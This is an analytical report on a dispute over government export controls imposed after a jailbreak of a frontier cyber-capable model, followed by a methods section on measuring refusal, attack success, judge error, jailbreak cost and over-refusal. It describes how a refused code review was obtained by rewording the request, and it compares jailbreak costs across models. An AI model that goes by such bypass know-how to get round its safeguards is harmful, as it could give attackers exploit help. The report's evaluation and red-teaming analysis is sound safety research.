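Senior technical staff from Anthropic travelled to Washington the weekend after the order. On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July. By then Anthropic had retrained a safety classifier. Anthropic says the classifier now blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The company also promised government testers earlier access to future models and their safeguards.

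The settlement did not resolve the original dispute. The government got the fix it had asked for, but has not published evidence that the bypass gave attackers anything dangerous. Anthropic blocked a behaviour that it still describes as routine defensive work. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards than Fable but came back first, which suggests that officials cared at least as much about who could use a model as about what it would answer.

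### Stopping access until the gap is closed

David Sacks, co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology and formerly the administration's AI czar, made the main public case for the order. He wrote on X on 13 June that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a jailbreak of the guardrails separating the consumer model from Mythos's unrestricted cyber abilities. The administration asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. Sacks said that Amodei refused and that the administration then issued the order "reluctantly".

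Sacks bases his central argument on Anthropic's own warnings. He argued that the company had promoted Mythos as a cyberweapon that needed regulation. He therefore found it hard to see how "a jailbreak allowing operability of a cyber weapon could be defined as not 'serious'", as quoted in Newswav's *US Govt’s export controls on Anthropic tied to safety fix*. He accused the company of having "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety". An unnamed source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic showed a "lack of seriousness" in handling the release, and that the order would never have come if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

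Anthropic's documents support the premise about capability. The company writes that Mythos 5 finds and exploits flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. In the system card, the technical report released with the models, it reports that Mythos 5 scores far ahead of Opus 4.8 on tests of skills such as exploit development. Only the safeguards keep that ability from Fable's users. An administration official told Axios that the government did not regard other available models as national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. On this reasoning, Haiku 4.5's ability to write the same demonstration does not matter, because Haiku has nothing more dangerous behind its safeguards.

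There is also a case for acting on Friday afternoon, before officials knew how far the bypass reached, though neither Sacks nor the officials put it this way. Suppose *p* is the chance that the bypass led to abilities of the kind Anthropic withholds, *H* is the harm attackers would then do before a fix, and *C* is the harm from switching the model off in the meantime. A shutdown that prevents the attackers' harm is worthwhile if *p* × *H* is greater than *C*. For example, if *H* is 100 times *C*, the shutdown is worthwhile when *p* is above 1%.

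The weak point of this argument is *p*. Moussouris and Anthropic both describe Amazon's report as containing nothing that only Mythos could do. A safeguard failure in a borderline case is some evidence that the safeguards might fail in central ones too, but all models fail in some borderline cases. If any failure were reason enough to switch off a Mythos-class model, no such model could stay in public use. Some officials may accept that conclusion. One told Axios that anything at Mythos's level or above would need to go through the administration.

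There is also little public information about the government's reasoning. The Commerce Department imposed the controls, but Anthropic says the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Sacks said his account was what he believed to be true after talking to people inside and outside government. His statement that Amodei refused to fix the jailbreak is therefore second-hand, though it is consistent with Anthropic's position that the finding didn't justify a recall.

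### Help that other tools already give

Moussouris and Stamos took the opposite view, and so did Anthropic in this case. Moussouris argued that defenders must be able to ask an AI system to repair the flaws in a file, explain why each repair matters and write tests that confirm it works. She called this "the most valuable thing an AI model can do for defensive security" and said it was "not a guardrail bypass."

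She also argued that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed", because a model that can't do it is worse at repairing code. The controls would not slow attackers either, since the United States cannot switch off foreign models or models that people have already downloaded. She had seen a similar mistake first-hand. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control agreement among several dozen countries, added rules on "intrusion software" so broad that they also covered people who report flaws and respond to break-ins. Moussouris served on the US expert group that spent years winning exemptions for defensive work.

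Stamos told Axios that Fable could write proofs of concept, but that only the Mythos models could turn them into fully autonomous attacks (*Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model*, 2026). Nobody could give Fable the entire Linux kernel and ask for every security flaw in it, he said, and Amazon did not claim otherwise. He organised an open letter to the Commerce Secretary and the National Cyber Director, which nearly 150 security leaders had signed by 16 June. The signers argued that the order had taken "the best models away from defenders". They also disputed the government's justification for the order, which was that Fable gave a unique "uplift". Mythos-class models were good at finding and exploiting flaws, they wrote, but "not uniquely good at these tasks" (Kahn, 2026, in Fortune).

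Anthropic made a narrower argument, about the standard for a recall. It wrote that no company can currently make a model that resists every jailbreak. It argued that if one narrow finding justified withdrawing a model from hundreds of millions of people, the same standard would "essentially halt all new model deployments" by every leading developer.

Moussouris's claim that there was no bypass is hard to accept. Fable refused the review when the researchers asked for it openly, then did much of the same work when they described it differently, so a safeguard failed to do what Anthropic had built it to do. Her own post opens by calling the document a paper on "guardrail bypass techniques". Her argument that the safeguard should never have blocked the work is stronger, and Anthropic partly agrees. It describes the request as a borderline case inside its safety margin, which it blocked out of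 caution.

Her prediction that any fix would weaken the model for defence has held up better than her claim that no fix was possible. Anthropic blocked the technique, and it admits that the fix also interfered with harmless requests.

A repair can also help an attacker. A model has to find a flaw before it can fix it, and Anthropic notes that attackers can sometimes build an exploit from a published security patch. The public's main protection here is that attackers could get the same repair elsewhere. This protection is strong for the flaws in Amazon's report but would disappear for a flaw that only a Mythos-class model could find.

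The signers' two main claims are also in tension. If Fable offers nothing that GPT-5.5 doesn't, defenders lose little without it. For its loss to do serious damage, Fable must do something that other models can't, and attackers might want that too. The letter's supporters have at least one good answer: the order also covered Mythos 5. Vetted organisations lost access because of a bypass in a different product, although Mythos 5 had done much better than its alternatives in Anthropic's tests. But this is an objection to the order's breadth, and it would be weaker against an order that covered only Fable.

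Not everyone making this case was well placed to judge the evidence. Anthropic had an obvious commercial interest, and it had asked Moussouris for her opinion. She wrote that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read the paper, and that the colleagues who signed the letter had not yet read it. Their signatures are good evidence of how much security professionals value these models, but they add little to what she reported about the bypass.

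### Friendly attackers and public results

FAR.AI and the UK AI Security Institute take another approach, breaking safeguards so that developers can fix them. FAR.AI publishes its results for different companies' models side by side, and the institute's researchers attack models before release. This work assumes that safeguards are worth having, as Sacks does, and that every safeguard has gaps, as Anthropic does. On this view, friendly testers should attack constantly and with software, because people working by hand can try too few attacks and hostile attackers will keep searching after a model's launch.

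The Fable episode is a good argument for them. Testers had spent thousands of hours on the safeguards before the launch. Two days after the launch, Amazon phoned the White House about a gap that its researchers had found, apparently by hand. The earlier testers may have missed the gap, or seen it and thought it unimportant. In either case, officials could have used a public list of the kinds of request that got through, with a judgement on each, to tell whether Amazon's finding was new.

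Comparable results across models might have helped even more. Suppose that on 11 June anyone could have looked up how Fable 5, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 handled the same few hundred security requests, with and without jailbreaks. Before issuing an order, officials could have checked the claim that other models gave the same help, rather than waiting for Anthropic to test it afterwards. But the results would have to measure how useful the answers were, which FAR.AI's do not. Officials could have used its leaderboard to see which model was easiest to jailbreak, but would have learned little about how much each jailbreak mattered.

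Constant testing also produces constant findings, and somebody has to decide how to respond to each one. Amazon's researchers were friendly testers, but their finding led to a worldwide shutdown within about a day of reaching the government. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, warned that the order could discourage AI companies from being open with the government about their models, according to Nolan. A company that expects a recall whenever someone finds a gap has less reason to invite testing. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google have since begun drafting a shared severity scale, which would help only if governments used it too.

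### Amazon, Anthropic and the government

The organisations at the centre of the episode each held views from more than one camp. Amazon set off the shutdown, and its cloud division still regards the capability as dangerous. In AWS's *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers*, its security chief, Amy Herzog, wrote that the most important objective for the guardrails is to keep adversaries from "the ability to do deep vulnerability research". She also wrote that Amazon is "eager to get Mythos-class models into the hands of defenders", a position Stamos could have endorsed. Her red team had worked with Anthropic on the new safeguards, much as FAR.AI would recommend. She was willing to sell Fable again once she believed it gave adversaries no "significant new security capabilities", which is very close to Anthropic's own test of uplift.

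Anthropic also holds parts of all three views. It kept Mythos from the public for the reason Sacks gives, and it says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent legal process. Under its own rules for Fable, it tries to block searches for flaws that other models can't find. It therefore disagrees with Sacks mostly about whether Amazon's finding involved such flaws, who should decide, and how quickly. It has also opened a programme for outside researchers to submit cyber jailbreaks of Fable, hoping that it and its partners will be "the first to find major jailbreaks and fix them".

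The US government said the risk was serious enough to cut off its allies' access. It then restored American defenders' access to Mythos 5 before it allowed the public to use Fable 5. CAISI, the government's testing body, helped check the new safeguards.

### Where the three views part

Some of the disagreement is about what a test score means. Testers found no universal jailbreak of Fable before the launch, and Amazon found a narrow one afterwards, but these results are compatible because they measure different things. Sacks treats any bypass of a Mythos-class model as a failure. Moussouris would not count help with repairs as a failure, so she and Sacks could report different success rates from the same transcripts. FAR.AI's approach makes scores comparable by applying one rule to every model, but someone still has to decide what the rule should count as a failure.

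They also differ on how hard the search is. Anthropic's defence depends on making universal jailbreaks "very expensive to produce" and catching the people who try. Amazon's finding seems to have taken little effort, but it reached only the outer band of blocked requests. An official who worries about Fable has to believe that an attacker can get from there to the abilities at the centre with the resources he has. The amount of manual work behind Amazon's narrow finding doesn't show whether he can, so evaluators would have to measure directly how much effort it takes to reach the centre.

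Anthropic's replication tests are the best public evidence of what attackers gain, but they cover only the flaws in Amazon's report. A more informative experiment would apply the same technique to Fable using flaws that Mythos 5 can find and Opus 4.8 can't. If Fable found them, Sacks would have been right about the danger even though the published examples were trivial. If it refused or failed, the second view would be much stronger. Anthropic says the technique exposed no capability unique to Mythos, but its post describes no test of this kind.

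Everyone in the dispute claims to be protecting defenders. Stamos wants the models available now because, he says, Chinese attackers are already stockpiling flaws that American defenders are racing to fix. Herzog wants companies and governments to have time to protect their systems before adversaries get the same abilities. Her approach gives defenders a head start only if they can use the strongest model while attackers can't, but for the first two weeks of the shutdown, the order kept Mythos 5 from defenders too.

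## What a refusal or compliance score shows

OpenAI reports a 91.5% refusal rate for Astra. That figure alone doesn't show what the other answers contained or how many times the testers tried each request. If they tried each request only once, Astra may be a good deal less safe than the figure suggests against an attacker who keeps trying.

Evaluators usually choose harmful requests, pair them with legitimate ones, decide how many attempts to allow, collect the answers, judge them and report a refusal or compliance score, in that order. A poor choice at almost any of these steps can change the score by tens of percentage points.

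### Four outcomes and four rates

A target system can respond to a harmful request in four ways. It can refuse, which here includes a classifier blocking the request. It can answer uselessly, with code that fails or facts that are wrong. It can answer correctly but harmlessly, for example by explaining how a type of flaw arises when the user wanted an exploit. Or it can give working help. Evaluators calculate the usual rates from counts of these outcomes:

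refusal rate = harmful requests refused ÷ harmful requests sent

attack success rate = answers the judge counts as successes ÷ harmful requests sent

harmful compliance rate = answers with working help ÷ harmful requests sent

false refusal rate = legitimate requests refused ÷ legitimate requests sent

Suppose a system receives 100 harmful requests. It refuses 60, gives useless answers to 15, harmless answers to 15, and working help with 10. Its refusal rate is 60% and its harmful compliance rate is 10%. Its attack success rate could be anywhere from 10% to 40%, depending on which answers the judge counts as successes. Counting every answer that isn't a refusal as harmful would overstate the harmful compliance rate fourfold.

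In the uplift formula, a refusal rate is evidence only about *s*, the chance of finding a working prompt, while a harmful compliance rate also reflects *u*, the usefulness of the answers. None of the four rates measures *a*, the advantage over other tools.

Saha, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Code*, came close to measuring all four outcomes for malicious programs. They sent 182 requests to coding agents, which are models that can create files and run commands. On average across seven models, the agents complied with 61% of requests and produced something harmful for 58%. The code was free of syntax errors for 52% and ran to the end for 27%. Roughly, then, the agents refused 39 requests in 100, gave harmless help with 3, wrote malicious code that failed for 31, and wrote malicious code that ran for 27.

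The compliance rate was more than twice the rate of running code. The 27% only approximates the rate of working help, because a program can finish without an error and still not do what the attacker wanted. The test may also miss some working programs, such as spyware designed to run until someone stops it.

The share of compliant responses that are harmful varies. When given a partly written malicious file to complete, the stronger models complied almost every time, but the average attack success rate was about 71%. The gap between the rate of compliance and the rate of harmful output was 3 percentage points in one setting and far larger in the other.

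### Choosing the requests

A model can refuse every malicious request in one test set and few in another, so a developer who uses only one set may overestimate the model's safety. In *MoCHA*, Zhou, Wahed and colleagues (2025) tested the same coding models on several sets of requests for malicious code. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B, refused all of the coding requests in AdvBench, a widely used set from 2023, but only 8% of the requests in MoCHA, the researchers' own set.

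AdvBench has only 36 coding requests, and its requests overall are blunt and similar. *The AI Safety Illusion*, a post on the forum LessWrong, measured the similarity between AdvBench's requests and found that more than 70% scored above 0.9. More than 11% were near-duplicates, with scores above 0.99. A model that has learned to react to one familiar phrasing can therefore refuse many similar requests. This weakness shows up when the same model's refusal rate falls sharply on a second test written by other people.

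MoCHA is larger and more varied, with more than 10,000 prompts in 13 categories, including ransomware and keyloggers (programs that record what a victim types). Some prompts make the whole request in one message, and others spread it over several. Zhou and colleagues kept two sets of 200 prompts for testing. One set covers only logic bombs (code that does damage when some condition is met), a category they left out of the training data to see whether models would recognise something new.

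The commercial models tested refused between 13% and 54.5% of prompts on average. Spreading a request over several messages cut refusal rates sharply, by 45 percentage points for GPT-4o. These models date from 2024, so the figures are mainly of historical interest.

MoCHA's measure also has a weakness that newer models don't remove, because it counts rejections and ignores the content of the answers. This is especially a problem when a request is spread over several messages, since the early ones may ask for something harmless and a model may be right to answer them. Zhou and colleagues checked by hand that the test prompts were malicious, but a rejection rate can't show how much of the malicious program a model had written by the end.

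*ClearHarm* (Hollinsworth, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) raises a different concern. Many test requests are dual use, so a small change of wording turns them into something any developer would allow. One request in an older set, StrongREJECT, becomes acceptable when a single word is removed, though the answer remains just as useful to someone with bad intentions. A search can drift especially easily from such requests to a permitted version.

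The ClearHarm dataset includes only "single-use" requests, which serve no purpose except attack. Its 179 requests cover five categories: biological, chemical, nuclear and conventional weapons, and malicious code. The researchers asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet to propose categories and then write the examples. They found that many jailbreaks that looked very effective on older datasets were much less helpful on this one.

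However, *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) reports higher attack success on the first 50 ClearHarm requests than on HarmBench, another older set. The two results don't strictly conflict, because Hollinsworth and colleagues had compared ClearHarm with sets other than HarmBench. Still, a more clearly harmful request isn't necessarily harder to get a model to answer.

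Single-use requests make scores easier to interpret, but they leave out most of what people argue about in cybersecurity. Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to review code for flaws, a request that could not appear in ClearHarm because it also has legitimate uses. A system could refuse all 179 ClearHarm requests and still give exploits to anyone who claimed to be testing a client's network. FAR.AI's technically specific requests have the same limitation. The harmful intent is more explicit in the rest of its collection, which Timm and colleagues call Propensity.

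### Pairing them with legitimate requests

A system that refuses everything gets a perfect refusal rate. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) therefore uses both harmful and benign requests to distinguish a real improvement from a general increase in refusals. Its benign sets, OR-Bench-Hard, FalseReject and PHTest, contain harmless requests that sound dangerous, but none is specific to cybersecurity.

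Scale AI's *Fortress* pairs each of its 1,010 expert-written harmful requests, 500 of which are public, with a benign request on a similar topic. For example, a request for a plan to repeat a crime might be paired with a request for a historical account of it. The risk score is the average share of harmful elements found in the answers, and the over-refusal score is the share of benign requests that the model refuses.

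| Model | Risk score (lower is safer) | Benign requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13.0 | 21.1% |
| o3 | 16.0 | 7.4% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 74.4 | 0.5% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a slightly lower risk score than o3, but it refused almost three times as many harmless requests, so o3 would probably have served most users better. Without the harmless twins, the test would not have revealed those extra refusals.

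FORTRESS is a good template for a cybersecurity test, but its own three domains are weapons of mass destruction and explosives, political violence and terrorism, and criminal and financial activity. The criminal domain may include some computer crime, but a model's FORTRESS score should not be quoted as evidence of how the model responds to hacking requests.

To work for cybersecurity, the design would also need some benign twins that look suspicious but come from real security work. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026), a version adapted for South Korea, describes the benign twin as sharing keywords or topics with the harmful request but having "clearly innocent intent". Such twins can identify models that react to alarming words, but they don't test how a model handles the programmer with the payment app, whose request is word for word the same as the thief's.

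Meta's CyberSecEval was an early attempt to measure both harmful compliance and false refusals in cybersecurity. Its first version, in 2023, tested how often models complied with requests to help with cyberattacks. The second, in 2024, added legitimate security requests that models might mistake for malicious ones. The models tested in those versions are long out of date.

The newer sets handle the two sides unevenly:

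| Test set | Harmful requests | Cyber content | What it scores | Benign twins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCHA | More than 10,000, with two test sets of 200 | All malicious code | Rejections | No |
| JAWS-Bench (Saha and colleagues) | 462 | All malicious code | Compliance, harm, syntax and running code | No |
| ClearHarm | 179 | One category of five | Depends on the judge the user chooses | No |
| FORTRESS | 1,010 | No cyber domain | Harmful elements in the answer | Yes |

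The missing twins matter most when developers train on a test set's own data. Zhou and colleagues trained a larger Qwen model on MoCHA's training prompts, and its average rejection rate rose from 49% to 80%. Its scores on general programming tests hardly changed, which they took as evidence that the training had preserved its usefulness. But those tests contain little or no security work, so they would not have detected whether the model had started refusing to explain malware to the analyst who has to remove it.

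### Fixing the number of attempts

A success rate also depends on how many attempts the evaluator allows. If each attempt succeeds with probability *q*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *q*)*ᵏ*

If each attempt independently has a *q* = 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41% after five attempts and 1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88% after twenty. One evaluator could therefore report that a system resists 90% of single attempts, while another reports that attackers succeed against the same system 88% of the time when allowed twenty.

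Like the retries in the ten-step operation, the attempts may not be independent, and very different patterns of refusal can produce the same 10% average. The cases in this table are invented.

| What lies behind the 10% average | 1 attempt | 5 attempts | 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every request works 10% of the time | 10% | 41% | 88% |
| Half the requests work 20% of the time, the rest never | 10% | 34% | 49% |
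| One request in ten always works, the rest never | 10% | 10% | 10% |

An evaluator who tries each request once can't tell these systems apart. After five attempts per request, the system in the bottom row already looks quite different from the others. For an attacker who wants one particular exploit, it is by far the worst system to face, unless his request is among the one in ten that always work.

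The number of attempts also has to match when evaluators compare models. If a developer allows one attempt on its own model and an outside tester allows twenty on a rival's, the rival's model will look worse even if the two are identical. The number of messages in each attempt has to match too, given the drop that Zhou and colleagues found when requests were spread over a conversation.

### Collecting the answers

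Two teams that send the same requests to the same model can get different safety scores if only one of them includes the standing instructions that a service adds to every conversation. The developer of Palmyra x6 ran its model on the public FORTRESS requests with and without its service's instructions. The *Palmyra x6 Technical Report* (2026) gives a safety score, which is 100 minus the risk score, of 58.4 without the instructions and 67.0 with them. The developer also used a single AI judge, whereas Scale AI uses a panel of three, so neither score should be ranked alongside Scale's own.

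Giving a model tools can also change the result. Saha and colleagues compared models working alone with the same models working as coding agents and found that attacks succeeded about 1.6 times as often against the agents. In the logs, agents refused at first and then did the work during later planning or tool use, so an evaluator who read only the opening reply would have recorded a refusal. For agents, scoring the files and commands that exist at the end of the run is safer.

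A jailbreak's success rate can also be low because the model is incompetent. Huang and colleagues found that smaller models were sometimes harder to jailbreak than larger ones because they couldn't follow the complicated instructions and gave incoherent replies. That protection would disappear if the developer made the model more capable without improving its safeguards. Such a model gives many useless answers and few refusals, which is a good reason to report the two separately.

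### Judging the answers

Most evaluators use a language model to judge answers, because people can't read tens of thousands of them. Huang and colleagues tested eight existing judges on 330 answers that contained no obvious refusal, all given in response to jailbreak prompts. Human readers had labelled 73 of these answers (22%) as successes by JailMeter's standard, which counts only complete answers to the original request. The counts below are calculated from the accuracy, precision and recall that the researchers report.

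| Judge | Real successes caught, of 73 | Other answers wrongly flagged, of 257 | Success rate it would report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword check plus Llama Guard, a safety filter | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| HarmBench's judge | 59 | 53 | 34% |
| JailbreakRadar's judge | 72 | 233 | 92% |
| JailMeter | 69 | 5 | 22% |

The same 330 answers give a success rate of 0% or 92%, depending on the judge. JailbreakRadar's judge tended to count any willing reply as a success. StrongREJECT's judge, which isn't in the table, missed about three quarters of the real successes.

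Accuracy is a poor guide to which judge to trust. The Llama Guard method flagged nothing and was still 78% accurate, because 78% of the answers were not successes. HarmBench's judge was only slightly more accurate, at 80%, but it caught 59 of the 73 successes.

JailMeter's result deserves some caution because Huang and colleagues built it to apply the same definition that their human readers used, while the other judges were built for other definitions. The questions covered six kinds of general harm and did not focus specifically on hacking. Most of the judges ran on GPT-4o mini, a weak model by current standards, and a newer model might make fewer mistakes with the same instructions. The spread between judges is a more dependable finding than JailMeter's lead. When the researchers rescored 11 published jailbreak methods with a smaller version of JailMeter, some scored far lower than their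 inventors had reported.

Even a fairly good judge can produce a misleading score when real successes are rare. Suppose a well-guarded system gives working help with 2% of 1,000 harmful requests, and the judge catches 90% of those cases but wrongly flags 5% of the rest.

- Of the 20 real cases, it catches 18.
- Of the other 980, it wrongly flags 49.
- It reports 67 successes, or 6.7%, of which 18 ÷ 67 ≈ 27% are real.

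The reported rate is more than three times the true one, and almost three quarters of the "jailbreaks" are false alarms. The same judge would do well on a weak system. If half the requests really got working help, the reported rate would be 47.5%, and about 95% of those successes would be real. Judge error therefore distorts the score most on the best-guarded systems, where developers most want an accurate number.

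An evaluator who knows the judge's error rates can correct for them. If *r* is the reported rate, *c* the share of real cases the judge catches and *f* the share of other answers it wrongly flags, then

true rate = (*r* − *f*) ÷ (*c* − *f*)

In the example this gives (0.067 − 0.05) ÷ (0.90 − 0.05) = 2%. But the result is sensitive to the judge's error rate. If the judge mistakenly flags 6% of the other answers instead of 5%, the same 6.7% implies a true rate of only 0.8%. For a system this well guarded, having a person read all 67 flagged answers is probably better than relying on the formula.

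Evaluators rarely know *f* precisely enough. Saha and colleagues checked 50 verdicts from the AI agent that ran the code and found all 50 correct, but an agent that errs almost 6% of the time would still have about a one in twenty chance of getting all 50 right. They also checked the judges for refusal and harm on 100 samples and found three disagreements with human readers, all involving a verdict of "unclear".

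Repeated attempts also make a judge's false positives add up. Suppose a system never gives working help, but the judge wrongly flags 5% of its answers. If the evaluator makes twenty attempts at each request and counts a request as jailbroken after one flagged answer, the system appears to fail on about 64% of requests (1 − 0.95²⁰). This assumes that the judge's mistakes are independent. In practice, a judge may repeat the same mistake on the same request, which would lower the figure.

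### What a jailbreak costs in quality

An answer can count as harmful and still be worse than the model's best work. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, set out to measure the difference. They took questions with known answers, in mathematics and biology, and made models refuse them. They then jailbroke the models and compared their accuracy with that of the unrestricted originals:

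jailbreak tax = (accuracy when unrestricted − accuracy when jailbroken) ÷ accuracy when unrestricted

The jailbroken accuracy covers only the questions the model answered, so the tax measures the quality of answers separately from refusals. Some methods barely reduced accuracy, while the worst removed up to 92% of a model's accuracy in mathematics. A method's success rate did not predict its tax. On one set of questions that Claude 3.5 Haiku normally refused, some methods got answers more than 99% of the time, yet accuracy fell by as much as 26%.

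Nikolić and colleagues also found that larger models lost about as much accuracy when jailbroken as smaller ones, at least among three sizes of Llama 3.1. Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic reached the opposite conclusion in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026). They tried 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, using five sets of harmless science questions. Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, while Opus 4.6, allowed to reason at length, lost 7.7%.

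The two studies used different jailbreaks, which may explain much of the disagreement. In the Anthropic study, weaker models often failed because they couldn't understand the altered question, while stronger models could. That advantage would matter less for other kinds of jailbreak. The later result is still the better guide to current systems, since its models are much closer to what attackers would use today. It is also inconvenient for Anthropic, which could otherwise have argued that jailbroken answers are too poor to worry about. Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to rely on a loss of quality when arguing that a model is safe.

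The losses behind the 7.7% average varied by question set. Opus 4.6 lost between nothing and about 6% of its accuracy on four of the five sets. On the fifth, which involves planning multi-step experiments with DNA, its accuracy fell from 97.0% to 73.2%, a loss of about a quarter. In a preliminary test on longer research tasks with tools, a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training lost 40% on average across nine jailbreaks. The researchers expect that a skilled attacker could adapt the jailbreaks to such tasks and lose less.

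Small losses can compound over a long task. If an operation needs ten correct answers and each is 7.7% less likely to be right than an unrestricted model's, the chance of getting all ten right is 0.923¹⁰ ≈ 45% of the unrestricted model's chance. This again assumes that errors are independent and that the attacker can't detect and repair them. Attackers can often find and fix errors in code by running it and asking for a correction, so the loss might be smaller in a hacking operation than in biology.

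The strongest attack in the Anthropic study was found by automated search and lowered Opus 4.6's scores on the question sets by only about 2%. An attacker who can find such a prompt gets nearly all of the model's capability. Even with an average jailbreak, Opus 4.6 scored higher on all five sets than Sonnet 4.5 did without one. A degraded answer from a very strong model can therefore still be better than an undegraded answer from the next model down, which is the comparison that matters for *a*.

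Neither study tested hacking. Saha and colleagues ran malicious code, and fewer than half of the harmful programs in their first setting worked. They did not report how often the same agents' ordinary programs ran, so it is unclear whether the jailbreaks or ordinary bugs caused the failures. Nikolić and colleagues named cybersecurity as a field where researchers could settle this kind of question if developers gave them access to unrestricted models. Researchers could give a jailbroken model and its unrestricted version the same exploit-writing tasks in a sandbox and count how many exploits worked.

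### Reporting the result

An average score may not show how often an attacker gets complete help. FORTRESS checks each answer against four to seven yes-or-no criteria and scores it by the share it meets. An average risk score of 25 could mean that a quarter of the answers met every criterion and the rest met none, or that every answer met a quarter of the criteria. An attacker would get complete help one time in four in the first case, but might never get anything usable in the second. Reporting how many answers met every criterion would distinguish the two.

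Luck can strongly affect scores on small test sets. ClearHarm's 179 requests cover five categories, or about 36 each if split evenly. A system that helps with 8% of requests for malicious code would still have about a 5% chance of refusing all 36, since 0.92³⁶ ≈ 0.05. With 200 requests and no failures, as in one of MoCHA's test sets, the failure rate that would still have a 5% chance of going undetected is about 1.5%. Getting that rate below 1% takes about 300 requests, all about hacking and all judged correctly.

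## How hard it is to find a jailbreak that works on cyber requests

An attacker who meets a refusal looks for a prompt that gets past it, so a safeguard's strength depends partly on how much that search costs. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* proposes measuring this by dividing the total cost of all attempts by the number of successes. Suppose one attack works once in 100 tries at 10 cents a try, and another works half the time at $100 a try. The first succeeds far less often but costs $10 per success, while the second costs $200. The measure suits hacking particularly well because attackers can retry, switch targets and get by on an occasional success.

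FAR.AI applied a measure of this kind to four companies' models in July 2026.

### FAR.AI's comparison of four models

Timm and colleagues tested the same 1,000 random and 500 expert-built prompts on the flagship models of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). The requests covered five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. A prompt that passed the three-quarters threshold in any one domain counted as a universal jailbreak.

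| Model | Found among 1,000 random prompts | Found among 500 expert prompts | Total | Average cost per jailbreak, random search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | 448 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | 249 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | above $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 0 | above $14,200 |

Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which the team had tested two weeks earlier, also yielded none.

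Expertise made a large difference on the two weaker models. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's prompts were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6.3% of the random ones, a ratio of about 12. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the ratio was about 26. The expert hadn't tailored the prompts to any model, and they worked best in the same domains where the random prompts did. The expert seems to have exploited the same weaknesses as the random prompts, only more efficiently, rather than found new ones. That may be why expertise didn't help on Fable 5 and Sol.

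These totals cover more than cyber requests, so a prompt that works on explosives but fails on hacking still counts toward Grok's 448. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, obscures this by stating that $58 was enough for an attack that worked in every domain tested. But according to the technical report, neither search found a universal jailbreak for biology on Grok 4.5.

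### The cost formula

FAR.AI reports two measures of cost that are easy to confuse. The simpler one divides the team's spending by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. This gives the $58 and $278 in the table, and $24 for Grok 4.5 in cyber alone. The cyber figure can be lower than the pooled one because a prompt that works in three domains counts only once in the pooled total.

The $24 figure can also be used to estimate roughly how many of Grok's 63 random finds worked on cyber requests. The team spent about 63 × $58 ≈ $3,650 on the random search. If a fifth of that went to cyber requests, $24 per jailbreak implies about 30 cyber jailbreaks.

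An attacker needs only one jailbreak, though, and he needs to know that it is reliable. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimate what a single attacker would spend to find and confirm one:

expected cost = price per attempt × attempts per prompt × prompts tried per success × duplication factor

The attacker in this model starts with the same eight-request screen as FAR.AI. He tests each prompt that survives on 95 more requests, for a total of 103, which is about how many it takes to tell a prompt that works 75% of the time from one that works 85% of the time. If a share *h* of prompts survives the screen, he makes an average of 8 + 95*h* requests per prompt.

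The duplication factor corrects for successful prompts that are variations on one idea. It equals 1 when the prompts are all different and rises as they become more alike, because a searcher who misses the shared idea misses all of them.

As a hypothetical example, suppose an attempt costs 2 cents, 10% of prompts survive the screen, one prompt in 50 is a universal jailbreak, and the duplication factor is 2. The attacker then makes 17.5 attempts per prompt and can expect to spend $0.02 × 17.5 × 50 × 2 = $35.

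### Cyber on its own

FAR.AI's figures for cyber requests alone, on this second measure, are:

| Model | Cost with the eight-request screen | Cost without it | Technical cyber requests blocked | Openly harmful cyber requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $206 | $954 | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $581 | $6,200 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | above $14,200 | above $14,200 | 100% | 100% |
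| GPT-5.6 Sol | above $14,200 | above $14,200 | 81% | 94% |

FAR.AI's headline claim is that costs differ more than a hundredfold between models, but it compares a $58 average with a $14,200 lower bound calculated using a different formula. When the same formula is used for every model, the gap for cyber requests is at least 69-fold for Grok and at least 24-fold for Gemini. The true gaps may be far larger, because $14,200 is only a lower bound, but the published numbers aren't enough to establish a hundredfold gap for these requests.

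The last two columns show how often the service blocked a plain request, with no jailbreak, before the model wrote anything. Anthropic's and OpenAI's services blocked most or all of these requests, while Google's and SpaceXAI's blocked none and relied on the model to refuse. This probably explains much of the difference in cost. However, FAR.AI sent no legitimate security requests, so its results don't show how often this blocking would stop them too.

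Some attackers wouldn't need to search for a jailbreak. When the team sent each request ten times without one, Grok 4.5 helped at least once with 3 of the 36 technical cyber requests, and Sol with 1. All four models refused the 36 openly harmful requests every time.

### What zero finds in 1,000 tries prove

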